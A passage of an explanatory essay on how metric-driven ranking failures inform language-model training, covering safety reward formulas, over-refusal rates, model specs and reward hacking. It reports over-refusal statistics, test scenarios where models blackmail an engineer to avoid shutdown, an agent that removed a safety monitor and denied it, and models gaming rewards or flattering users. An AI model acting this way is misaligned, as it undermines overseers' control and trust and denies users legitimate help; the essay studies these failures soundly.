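If 60% of the data is about helpfulness, the result is 62%, so the full answer gets the higher reward. If only 40% is about helpfulness, the result is 48%, and the refusal gets the higher reward, even though the workers' opinions are the same. A reward model can often detect red-teaming from the request itself, so the data mixture matters most for ambiguous requests like the one about cleaning products.

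The red-teaming data also favoured evasion. A vague refusal is nearly always harmless, and according to *Constitutional AI*, crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests. The resulting model could remain evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable question.

### Two reward models and a switch

Meta separated the goals in Llama 2, a family of language models it released in July 2023. It trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, then used a rule to decide which score counted:

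- If Meta had tagged the request as risky, or the answer's safety score was below 0.15, the reward was the safety score.
- Otherwise, the reward was the helpfulness score.

Meta also rescaled the scores before training. Leaving that aside, the rule would treat three possible answers about cleaning products like this, with invented scores:

| Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward if the request is untagged | Reward if the request is tagged |
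|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for making the gas | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| What not to mix, and why | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Refusal | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.95 |

The rule blocks the dangerous answer in both cases, even if its helpfulness score is high enough to outweigh the danger in a weighted sum. But once Meta has tagged a request, helpfulness no longer affects the score, so the refusal ranks higher. The result then depends on who tags the requests and how broadly they apply the tag.

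Llama 2 did refuse too much. In 2023 Röttger and colleagues published XSTest, which includes 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. A Llama 2 chat model with 70 billion parameters fully refused 38% of them. The switching rule may not be the main reason, since Meta also fine-tuned the model on examples of safe answers.

### A limit with an adjustable penalty

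In *Safe RLHF*, Dai and colleagues (2023) at Peking University treated safety as a constraint. They trained a reward model on judgements of helpfulness and a "cost model" on judgements of harm. They then trained the language model to maximise reward while keeping its average cost under a limit. An answer with a cost at or below zero counts as safe.

Reinforcement learning needs a single number to raise, so the method turns the limit into a penalty:

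score = reward − λ × (cost − d)

The multiplier λ works like a weight, except that the software keeps adjusting it. If the average cost is above the limit, λ goes up and harmful answers lose more. If the average is below the limit, λ goes down. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that also take images, gives an update rule for a limit of zero:

ln(new λ) = ln(old λ) + α × old λ × average cost

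Here α sets how fast λ moves. The following invented example starts with λ at 1 and uses an α of 0.5. It follows two answers to one request, a risky one with a reward of 2.5 and a cost of 1, and a cautious one with a reward of 0.6 and a cost of −0.4:

| Round | Average cost of the model's answers | New λ | Score of risky answer | Score of cautious answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
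| 1 | 0.4 (over the limit) | 1.22 | 1.28 | 1.09 |
| 2 | 0.3 (over) | 1.47 | 1.03 | 1.19 |
| 3 | 0.1 (over) | 1.58 | 0.92 | 1.23 |
| 4 | −0.1 (within the limit) | 1.46 | 1.04 | 1.18 |

At first, training favours the risky answer. The model keeps breaking the limit, so λ keeps rising, and after the second round the cautious answer scores higher. Once the average cost is within the limit, λ starts to fall. YouTube's software for its ranking weights works similarly, in that people choose the limit and the software finds the weight.

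Dai and colleagues applied the method to a small model in three rounds, adding new red-teaming data as they went. On their test prompts, the share of harmful answers fell from 53% to about 2.5%, and people also rated the final model as more helpful than the original. The original had little safety training, which left a lot of room to improve both helpfulness and harmlessness.

The limit's main weakness is that it applies to an average. If 99 answers have a cost of −0.1 and one has a cost of 9, the average is −0.009 and the model passes, even though one answer was very unsafe. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this problem safety compensation, in which excessive caution on some requests offsets unsafe answers to others. It applies the constraint to each request instead.

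The average in training may also differ from the average in use. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu and colleagues (2025) point out that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its limit, and they add a statistical guarantee. But every version relies on the cost model. If that model assigns low costs to dangerous answers, the limit will appear to be met.

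Changing the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness usually requires retraining the model. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) proposes leaving the model unchanged and applying the trade-off between reward and cost while the model writes its answer.

### Rewarding the safest useful answer

For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI stopped asking the model to choose between answering and refusing. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) argues that a decision based on what the user seems to intend works badly when the intention is unclear. OpenAI now judges the answer instead of the request. It first fine-tunes the model on examples that reason about its safety policies, then gives each answer a reward of

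reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A severe breach of policy lowers the safety score more than a slight one. The helpfulness score gives credit for doing what the user asked and for indirect help, such as suggesting a safer way to reach the same goal.

With new invented scores for the three answers about cleaning products, multiplication gives this:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
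|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for making the gas | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| What not to mix, and what to do after breathing fumes | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

The useful warning easily scores highest, and a bare refusal scores no better than the dangerous instructions. A weighted sum could also pick the warning, but only with suitable weights. With weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, the instructions would score 0.82 and the warning 0.76. As with YouTube's 2019 formula, one low number can make the whole score low. OpenAI wants this effect for dangerous answers, though it may be a defect when ranking videos.

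OpenAI compared GPT-5 with its earlier model o3 and found that GPT-5 was safer on requests with both good and bad uses. It was also substantially more helpful, and its remaining mistakes were less severe. GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, so that comparison can't isolate the effect of the new reward. OpenAI's controlled experiments found differences in the same direction and are better evidence, though OpenAI also ran those.

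The method makes the scoring model's task more difficult, because judging whether a partial explanation of a chemical reaction would help a poisoner is much harder than checking whether an answer is a refusal. An answer that the scoring model judges to be vague may contain the one detail that somebody was missing.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that also moves away from bare refusals, by training models to explain themselves and offer safer alternatives. Its own method is more conservative because it changes only what a refusal contains, not when the model refuses.

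### Refusals and harmful answers in 2026 models

Developers report both error rates in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's 2026 tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected organizations, show the trade-off in figures. The tests use single messages on sensitive subjects, some of which break Anthropic's rules and some of which don't:

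| Model | Harmless response to a harmful request | Refusal of a harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.27% | 0.71% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 97.84% | 0.06% |

Mythos Preview refused about a twelfth as many harmless requests as Opus 4.6, but gave harmful answers about three times as often. Which model is better depends partly on how many users have bad intentions and how serious the harm would be. Suppose a chatbot receives 100,000 harmless requests on sensitive subjects and 1,000 harmful ones. At these rates, Opus 4.6 would wrongly refuse 710 requests and give 7 harmful answers, while Mythos Preview would wrongly refuse 60 and give 22. Most people would accept 15 more harmful answers in exchange for 650 fewer wrongful refusals if the answers were crude insults, but few would if they were instructions for a working bomb.

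Nearly all of the difference in average rates of harmful answers came from requests about illegal and controlled drugs, where Mythos Preview failed more than 25% of the time and Opus 4.6 less than 5%. A developer could fix that weakness without making the model more cautious about anything else, so the difference may be due more to one gap in the training than to a trade-off the company had to accept.

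Later models kept over-refusal low. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 had a high rate of harmless answers and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. When it released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic also reported very low over-refusal, but said some of their answers to people talking about suicide and self-harm were worse. Anthropic mostly dealt with these problems by changing the chatbot's system prompt, and planned to address them in training later.

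For the most dangerous subjects, Anthropic relies on separate software called classifiers rather than the model's own judgement. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, but Fable 5, which anyone can use, has extra safeguards. Its classifiers detect risky queries, such as those about cyberattacks, and pass them to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it had set these safeguards conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. They were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This is not an over-refusal rate, because it includes sessions in which the safeguards were right to step in, and because the user still gets an answer from the weaker model.

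This arrangement makes it unusually easy to measure how much safeguards reduce performance, because comparisons between different models can't separate the effect of safeguards from everything else that changed. In September 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, again one model with two levels of safeguards, and reported both in the same table of results. On Terminal-Bench, which tests whether a model can complete tasks by typing commands into a computer, the version with stronger safeguards scored 5.1 points lower. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a developer's blog post, reports that Anthropic attributed the gap to cybersecurity safeguards affecting tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

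Anthropic accepted the loss knowingly. Its *System Card* (2026) for the two models says the company chose a wider safety margin because Fable 5.1 was better at cyberattacks, and that the classifiers would still block some harmless uses. They made fewer such mistakes than Fable 5's classifiers had at launch, but were more likely to intervene than those of Opus 5, which was less capable at cyberattacks.

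Developers can also make a request less ambiguous by finding out more about the person or their purpose. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that organizations doing cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to the version with fewer restrictions. Anthropic also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 tends to raise concerns about the aim of a request earlier in a conversation than previous models did. Neither approach changes how the developer weighs help against harm, but both can reduce the number of people who get the wrong answer. However, vetting works only for people backed by an organization, and anyone can lie about their purpose.

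### Written principles with firm boundaries

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, puts into words the kind of balance that reward formulas express in numbers. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized the document around five values: its models should be faithful to what people intend, do as little harm as possible, be honest and open, help people make their own choices, and act with care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that as models do more on their own, they run into situations their instructions don't cover, and they need to understand what people want to use good judgement.

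The Spec relies on an order of authority, which it calls the chain of command, rather than on weights for the five values. OpenAI sets boundaries, developers who build products on its models give instructions within them, and users direct the model within whatever limits remain. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most rules are defaults which users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that nobody outside OpenAI can override a "root" rule, a user can override a user-level principle by saying so, and context can implicitly override a guideline.

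Under a scheme like this, a company that makes an app for children could tell the model to avoid discussing poisonous gas and refer questions to a parent. Someone who writes warning labels could ask for more chemistry than usual. Neither could get a plan for gassing a building, because the firm limits apply whatever the developer or user says. OpenAI's earlier *Model Spec* (2025) already ruled out helping with severe harms such as acts of violence, and Mowshowitz reports that the October 2026 update left the "red lines" unchanged.

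The firm limits work as constraints, but the defaults leave many decisions to the model. Under the Spec, the model should consider how people might feel after more thought. If someone wants to send an angry email, for example, the model can point out that they may regret it, but should not treat its guess about their future opinion as their decision. Another rule addresses the sort of flattery that GPT-4o produced in April 2025. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users can ask the model to argue for one side, but it should not assume they want this merely because it thinks they would like to hear it.

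Outsiders can read written principles and object to them, and OpenAI has asked the public where it got the balance wrong. But written principles are vaguer than a formula. Mowshowitz points out that the five values often conflict, and argues that many of the new examples have answers so obvious that they don't show what to do in a hard case. This complaint seems fair, because two people could agree with every value in the Spec and still disagree about how much a model should say about bleach.

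Writing a principle down also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec. Constantin notes that a week before the update, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

### Teaching reasons instead of test answers

The obvious way to teach a principle is to train on examples of a model following it. Anthropic has tested how well this works. In one set of tests, the model acts as an agent inside a fictional company and can reach its goal by doing something wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer who is about to shut it down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained versions of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, on different kinds of data and measured how often each one misbehaved. The results are averages over three such tests, and the amounts of data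 are in tokens:

| Training data | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it behaves well and explains its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

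Thousands of examples of good behaviour in nearly the same situation made little difference by themselves, but examples that included the reasons for the behaviour worked much better. The last row is the most surprising, because the AI faced no dilemma in those conversations. Instead, a person asked for advice, such as whether to get around a rule for a good cause, and the AI gave a thoughtful reply in line with the constitution Anthropic has written for Claude. These conversations worked as well as 28 times as much data that closely resembled the test.

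The methods differed more outside the test. Training on similar dilemmas improved test scores, but the resulting models did no better in separate automated audits of their behaviour. The model trained on advice did best in those audits. Anthropic had used data on similar dilemmas to train Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it still misbehaved much more often than later Claude models in situations far from its training. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without greatly reducing it.

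It is less certain that the reasons themselves made the difference. To produce the advice data, Claude was given the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote each reply. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%, so training on advice about dilemmas is not enough if the advice is mediocre. But the rewriting may have improved the replies in several ways besides their reasoning.

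Other results make the explanation more plausible. Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, and its rate of blackmail in one test fell from 65% to 19%. Researchers in a fellowship programme at Anthropic had models read explanations of their intended values before any training on examples. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* reports that these models followed the values better, even in situations that were not in their training.

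The same research found a gap in ordinary harmlessness training. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all of that training consisted of conversations in which the model could only talk. This training was good enough for a chatbot, but it didn't carry over well to an agent that could send emails and run programs. Adding descriptions of such tools to the old training conversations substantially reduced misbehaviour in the tests, even though the tools were of no use in those conversations.

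Anthropic has not solved the general problem. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A different team at Anthropic had published *Teaching Claude Why* seven months earlier. The two accounts are compatible because in that work Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training data generalizes much better than other data, and they tested this on older models with a limited set of tests.

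## Which ranking lessons apply to language models

When Anthropic trained Claude on dilemmas that resembled its tests, the scores improved but the model did no better in separate audits. Most of the other cases also involved a good result that hid a fault:

| Case | Proxy metric | What tests showed | What they missed | Who found the fault | What fixed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Search | Clicks, raters' scores | Nothing published for the queries that failed | Rare queries with few good pages | Searchers and reporters | More weight on authoritative pages; effect unpublished |
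| Bing | Queries and revenue per user | Both rose | Searches were failing | Microsoft's own staff | Sessions per user as a key metric |
| YouTube | Clicks, then watch time | More clicks, then more watch time | Whether viewers were glad they watched | Staff and outside critics | Predicted ratings and quality signals |
| Facebook | Points for likes, comments and reshares | Daily users mostly rose | Publishers and parties wrote for the formula | Internal researchers, publishers | Less weight on comments, shares and anger |
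| X | Predicted replies, likes and reposts | More time on the platform | Hostile posts that readers didn't want | Outside researchers | More weight on replies to friends; effect unverified |
| LinkedIn and Spotify | Likely hires; podcast streams | Spotify's streams rose | Too few women in LinkedIn's lists; less variety per Spotify listener | The companies' researchers | Minimum counts; a target mix of content |
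| Pinterest | Saves and clicks | An offline score for image search rose | Pins had come to look alike to the model | Pinterest's engineers | A test that counts ties against the model |
| ChatGPT | Thumbs ratings | A favourable A/B test | Flattery | Users, after some testers had doubts | An older model, new sycophancy tests |
| Helpful and harmless training | Annotators' preferences | Fewer harmful answers | Evasion and over-refusal | Developers and outside researchers | Rewards for safe, useful answers |

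People found most of these faults by looking at what the system produced, and seldom through the metric the company had chosen to judge it. But these cases aren't a random sample. Most are public because something went wrong or because a company wanted to describe a solution, so they can show how such failures happen but not how often.

Five lessons seem to follow from the ranking cases. Some have direct support from experiments on language models, while others rest mostly on analogy.

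### Goals left out of the formula tend to suffer

YouTube wanted people to enjoy videos but measured clicks, so misleading thumbnails spread, and arguments did well on Facebook because it measured comments when it wanted friendly conversation. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that, under certain conditions, optimizing a measure that omits part of what matters will unavoidably make the overall result worse.

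In their model, a person cares about several things but tells a system to increase only some of them. One of their examples is a platform that cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of its community. It wants the highest total, but the squares of the four numbers can't add up to more than 100, which represents people's limited attention. The platform's formula includes only revenue and quality. With invented starting values, the results might be:

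| Stage | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Formula's total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The platform benefits at first because it started with so little revenue and quality. After the midpoint, each further gain in revenue and quality is worth less than the diversity and well-being lost, even though the formula's total keeps improving steadily.

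The general theorem says that the true total can fall below any level, however low, if three conditions hold:

- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every level u, the possible states worth at least u form a closed and bounded set.
- At least one omitted goal can fall far enough.
- The system keeps optimizing the same incomplete formula towards its maximum.

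In the example, diversity and well-being can't fall below zero, so the loss is limited.

Real rankers don't necessarily optimize their formulas fully. Facebook reduced harmful content without losing activity when it stopped counting angry reactions, and LinkedIn made its lists representative without a significant drop in messages. In the model, a system that had fully optimized its formula couldn't improve an omitted goal without doing worse on another, so these rankers evidently still had room to improve.

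Meta's experiment with "Love" reactions gives direct evidence from a language model. People often give a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. Han and colleagues report that as Meta raised the weight on predicted hearts, the share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% and then 2.8%. With the highest weight, the assistant sometimes said goodbye several times in a row to someone typing gibberish. Average helpfulness scores fell by 4% with the lower weight and 16% with the higher one, even though helpfulness had the largest weight of all. Including a goal in the formula therefore does not always protect it.

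Other work on language models reaches similar conclusions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes models that learned to write long, confident answers because these scored well, even though they weren't more helpful. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), concludes that optimizing hard against an imperfect reward model eventually lowers the true quality of answers. Developers therefore penalize drift from the starting model or stop training early. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) places Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among several that consider limiting how hard a system optimizes.

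Training a model to win over an audience doesn't always make its output more harmful, however. El and Zou trained two models in two ways to do this, and harmful content rose in 18 of their 20 comparisons. In the other two, a Llama model trained to write more engaging social media posts produced less disinformation, with the rate falling from 7.78% to as low as 5.53%. A model can also become more deceptive without becoming much more persuasive. In one sales experiment, the share of deceptive pitches rose from 0.91% to 1.43% while sales hardly changed.

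El and Zou also tested some of Llama's sales pitches on real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). This result partly answers the objection that their simulated audience was unrealistic, but only for one model and one task.

### Short tests can point the wrong way

Facebook's quality-signal holdout and YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos both produced early results that later reversed, but reviews of past tests at Microsoft and Netflix suggest such reversals are uncommon.

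*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains how engagement can rise while people become worse off. It compares a platform to a party host who sees an empty bowl of potato chips and refills it, although the guest who ate them was hoping to stop. In the paper's model, each person has a thoughtful side that decides whether to visit the platform and an impulsive side that can keep them there.

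While a person is still interested, each item gives them a value of v, but costs them W, the value of what they could be doing instead. After each item, there is a probability q that they are still interested. Once they have lost interest, the impulsive side can still keep them watching, with a probability p after each item. On average,

session length = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

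Suppose v is 1.5 and W is 1, so each wanted item brings a net benefit of 0.5 and each unwanted one a loss of 1:

| Version | q | p | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| More interesting | 0.83 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 3.0 |
| More tempting | 0.80 | 0.50 | 5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Even more tempting | 0.80 | 0.75 | 5 | 3 | −0.5 |

Sessions grow from five items to six in both the second and third versions, but people benefit only in the second. An A/B test that records only session length gives the same result for both, however many people it includes. In the last version, people who know what will happen stay away. Engagement therefore rises steadily as temptation grows, until people suddenly quit.

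Engagement is a reasonable guide if little of the content is tempting in this way and all of it has about the same value. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms test this by surveying users to see whether longer sessions go with greater satisfaction. They also point out that people may stay longer because they need more time to get what they came for, as with a series of long instructional videos where one short one would do. A chatbot could likewise lengthen conversations by spreading an answer over several messages.

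None of this shows that early results have reversed for a language model, and neither OpenAI nor Meta mentions a long holdout in its account of its live test.

### Changes that look good alone can combine badly

The main evidence for this lesson comes from a language model. OpenAI's April 2025 update combined changes that had each looked beneficial on its own, but outsiders can't confirm which combination caused the problem.

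The ranking cases give weaker support for the claim that changes can work separately but fail together. Facebook's bonus for live videos and its demotion of harmful posts could each make sense alone, but together they let harmful live videos outrank ordinary posts. But none of the cases includes an experiment on whether changes that passed separate tests also worked together, so they don't show how common the problem is.

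Meta's experiment suggests how two changes that cause no obvious harm alone could cause harm together in a language model. People seldom give hearts to refusals, so the reward model that predicted hearts sometimes penalized appropriate refusals. Filtering the training data hardly helped, so Meta left the bias in place and relied on a separate safety reward to counteract it. If a later update weakened the safety reward, the bias could start to affect the assistant's answers. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for its flattering update.

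Testing every combination of five changes would take 32 training runs, including one with no changes. If each run took one to two days, as at Meta, running them one after another would take one to two months. A method that needs only six runs is to train one version with all five changes and then five more, each with one change removed. This would show which changes cause harm when combined with the other four, though it wouldn't reveal every interaction.

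### Limits usually protect a goal better than weights

YouTube's live test provides the clearest comparison. A secondary metric fell much less when software adjusted the weight to meet a minimum than when the weight was fixed. LinkedIn's minimum counts also did what the company wanted. Facebook demoted posts by cutting their scores by a percentage, but this failed against posts with enormous scores. A cap would have stopped those posts.

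A limit can also protect the wrong thing. Facebook was unwilling to reduce the spread of false content if that meant a material loss of meaningful interactions, so its limit protected a proxy metric and left users worse off. Llama 2's safety rule did not reward helpfulness on requests that Meta had tagged as risky, and the model refused too many harmless requests.

Experiments on language models mostly favour limits over fixed weights. *Safe RLHF* compared an adjustable penalty with fixed weights and found that the penalty better handled the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers wanted to limit the harm in every answer, but this was too hard to train for, so they limited the average harm instead.

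*Beyond Correctness* (2025) tests a related idea on models learning mathematics, with one score for the final answer and another for the steps leading to it. When the researchers trained models on a weighted sum of the two scores, the models exploited the score for the steps. Their answers lost almost all variety and were less accurate than those of models trained on the final-answer score alone. Using the score for the steps only to filter the training examples worked much better. A filter differs slightly from a limit, but both prevent a high score on one measure from making up for a low score on another.

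Developers can also limit the reward itself. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a method that first trains a model with no restraint. A judge more reliable than the reward model then evaluates the answers to find the point beyond which a higher reward no longer means a better answer. The developer trains the model again, stopping at that point. The method requires such a judge for at least a sample of answers.

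However, limits make training harder. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) criticizes Safe RLHF as more complex and less stable than ordinary RLHF because the model and the penalty change at the same time. *L3Ms* (2024) found that such penalties were extremely sensitive to how fast they adjusted, and proposed a different kind of penalty to keep the model within its limits.

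Han and colleagues suggest a limit for Meta's assistant as well. Meta could reward predicted hearts only when an answer also scores high for helpfulness, instead of adding up weighted rewards. The assistant could then say goodbye when a conversation was ending but wouldn't be rewarded for saying it at random. Han and colleagues haven't tested this.

### People adapt to the formula, and so do models

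Creators on YouTube, and publishers and political parties on Facebook, changed what they made to suit the platforms' ranking formulas. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, an account of a 2020 workshop on recommenders, relates such problems to Goodhart's law, the principle that using a metric as a target changes what the metric means. The published tests at LinkedIn, Spotify and Pinterest provide little evidence about this effect because they weren't designed to detect it.

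A language model can adapt to what developers reward during training, whereas Facebook's publishers had to see which posts did well and then change what they wrote. Meta's assistant, for example, learned to say "bye" during training, before any user had seen the new version. The evidence that models adapt to what developers reward is therefore stronger than the evidence that publishers adapt to what a ranking formula rewards.

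People may also change their behaviour to teach a system what they want. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) extends Kleinberg and colleagues' model to cover this. In one example, someone wants calm music while working but gets absorbed in songs by a favourite singer. If the singer's songs hold their attention for 20 minutes on average and calm music for 10, a system that maximizes listening time will recommend the singer. To get calm music instead, the listener has to decline the singer's songs more than half the time.

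With each refusal, the listener gives up some enjoyment now and benefits only later. Shirali proves that people who look far enough ahead can steer the system, while the rest end up with whatever serves the system's goal. Even a small signal that takes effort, such as an extra click to show disapproval, greatly reduces how far ahead people need to look. The same reasoning could apply to an engineer who wants a quick answer from a chatbot whose company earns more from long conversations.

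Shirali's result is theoretical, and real people may not make the effort, since few of them use the controls that platforms already offer.

### Where language models differ from rankers

A language model writes new text instead of choosing existing items, so it can exploit a flawed reward more easily than a ranker can. Writing new text also helps developers, because the model can produce a good answer to a question that nobody has answered well before. Google's ranker couldn't write a good page when it had few that matched a question about the Holocaust.

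Rankers are also easier to correct than language models, because engineers can change a weight without replacing the model. Language model developers can make some quick fixes, such as editing a system prompt or adding a classifier, but these leave the model's training unchanged.

Ease of correction matters because one of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's two proposed remedies depends on it. The first remedy is to stop the system from affecting anything its formula leaves out, which is hard when nobody can list all those things. The second is to keep updating the formula to cover whatever people currently care about most, much as YouTube moved from clicks to watch time to satisfaction. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this works if the system never sacrifices one goal without a gain in another and changes the world slowly enough for people to respond. Frequent updates are easier for a company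 that only has to edit a formula.

This difference may shrink if platforms train rankers directly to maximize reward, as the essay by RecsysML + LLMs proposes. The essay acknowledges, however, that hand-written formulas are transparent and easy to check. Platforms that train rankers this way would take on some of the problems that language model developers have.

Search and recommendation platforms can count clicks within seconds, but useful feedback on a chatbot is scarce. Meta's live test covered a million prompts in each group, yet only about 1,000 answers in the control group received a heart. The 9.7% gain for the lower weight therefore has a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. Long tasks are even harder to measure, because an agent that works for a day produces only one result, which someone then has to judge. But developers can often check computer code or mathematical answers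 automatically, which gives a more reliable measure than a click.

A ranker also applies the same formula whether or not engineers are testing it, and an A/B test takes place in ordinary use. But developers test language models in artificial situations before release, and a model that could recognize those situations might behave well only in them. The model that Williams and colleagues trained learned to treat easily manipulated users differently from everyone else. That doesn't show that models recognize tests, but a model that can distinguish between types of users might also learn to distinguish testers from users.

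Agents may also interfere with the people overseeing them, as one of OpenAI's did when it removed a safety monitor. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose updating the system's goal repeatedly, which assumes that the system won't obstruct people who want to change it. That assumption is safe for Pinterest's formula, but developers can't rely on it with an agent.

### The debate about recommender alignment

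Researchers were comparing ranking and AI alignment before ChatGPT existed. In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Vendrov and Nixon argued that making recommenders serve people's real interests would also help align artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most tasks.

Vendrov and Nixon's best argument is that researchers can learn faster from systems that billions of people already use. Platforms have enormous records of human decisions, so researchers can test ways of learning from feedback at a realistic scale. Spammers and intelligence agencies constantly try to manipulate rankers, which tests these systems more severely than a company's own staff could. Vendrov and Nixon also hoped that people would one day tell recommenders their long-term goals in ordinary language. Facebook's chatbot for adjusting interests is a step in that direction.

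Vendrov and Nixon guessed that fully solving the alignment problem for recommenders would solve 1% to 10% of it for AGI, but they could imagine the true figure being 0.1% or 90%. They also thought there was about a 30% chance that their analysis was seriously wrong.

Both later worked on *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021), which argues that recommender companies could also learn from research on AI alignment. It found that staff at these companies typically identify a problem such as clickbait, train a classifier on examples that people have labelled, and then adjust the ranking. OpenAI's response to sycophancy in GPT-4o followed a similar pattern.

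Stray and colleagues call this approach "fundamentally reactive". Designers fix one problem at a time, often after the harm has spread, and tend to fix the problems they happen to notice. Fixing one problem can also create another. For example, ranking by time spent instead of clicks reduces clickbait but may encourage compulsive use. Stray and colleagues recommend involving the people a system affects before it goes wrong. In one project, volunteer drivers, donors, recipients and staff at a food charity helped design the algorithm that matched donations to recipients. The project's researchers reported that food was shared more fairly and that participants saw the new system as fairer. Stray and colleagues also suggest showing people a summary of what they watched over a month and asking how well it fits their goals.

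In a reply to Vendrov and Nixon, an engineer who worked on Netflix's recommender objected that the idea of aligning a recommender was too vague, and didn't know what it would mean to measure it. The engineer said people would surely prefer Netflix's recommendations to random ones. But people may say they want uplifting documentaries and then watch crime shows, and if recommending the documentaries led more people to cancel, the engineer thought it would be unclear what they really wanted. The engineer also argued that Netflix has a reason to offer what people think is worth paying for, because it earns money from subscriptions, not from viewing time.

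The argument about subscriptions has some merit. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a person's thoughtful side decides whether to use a service at all, so paying for another month is better evidence of what people want than watching another episode. But beating random recommendations is a very low standard. Another participant in the discussion proposed a slightly higher one: people should be better off because the recommender exists. That participant said YouTube's recommendations made them spend more time there than they wanted.

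Researchers have since tried to make the idea easier to measure. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), by specialists in fields including journalism, law, psychology and AI alignment, sets out values that matter for recommenders and ways to measure them. The Partnership on AI workshop suggested paying users for regular, detailed feedback, because too few people answer voluntary surveys. Language model developers already pay people to compare answers, but Meta turned to free reactions from users because it worried that paid annotators didn't share ordinary users' priorities.

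In their essay, Vendrov and Nixon blamed recommenders for harm to relationships, reduced mental capacity and political radicalization. In October 2021, after a reader's comment, they added a note in which they called the evidence for such harms "quite weak and speculative" but said their main argument didn't depend much on it. That seems right, because a ranker can be useful for studying trade-offs even if it does little damage. The correction does make fixing recommenders look less urgent for its own sake.

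Methods have since passed from recommender systems to language models, though not quite as Vendrov and Nixon had hoped. Han and colleagues say that recommender systems' long use of clicks and likes inspired their work on hearts at Meta. Their assistant then learned to pursue hearts, much as YouTube's creators had pursued clicks. Vendrov and Nixon had warned of a more serious risk. If methods that work on recommenders stop working on more capable AI, success with recommenders could lead people to trust that AI too much.
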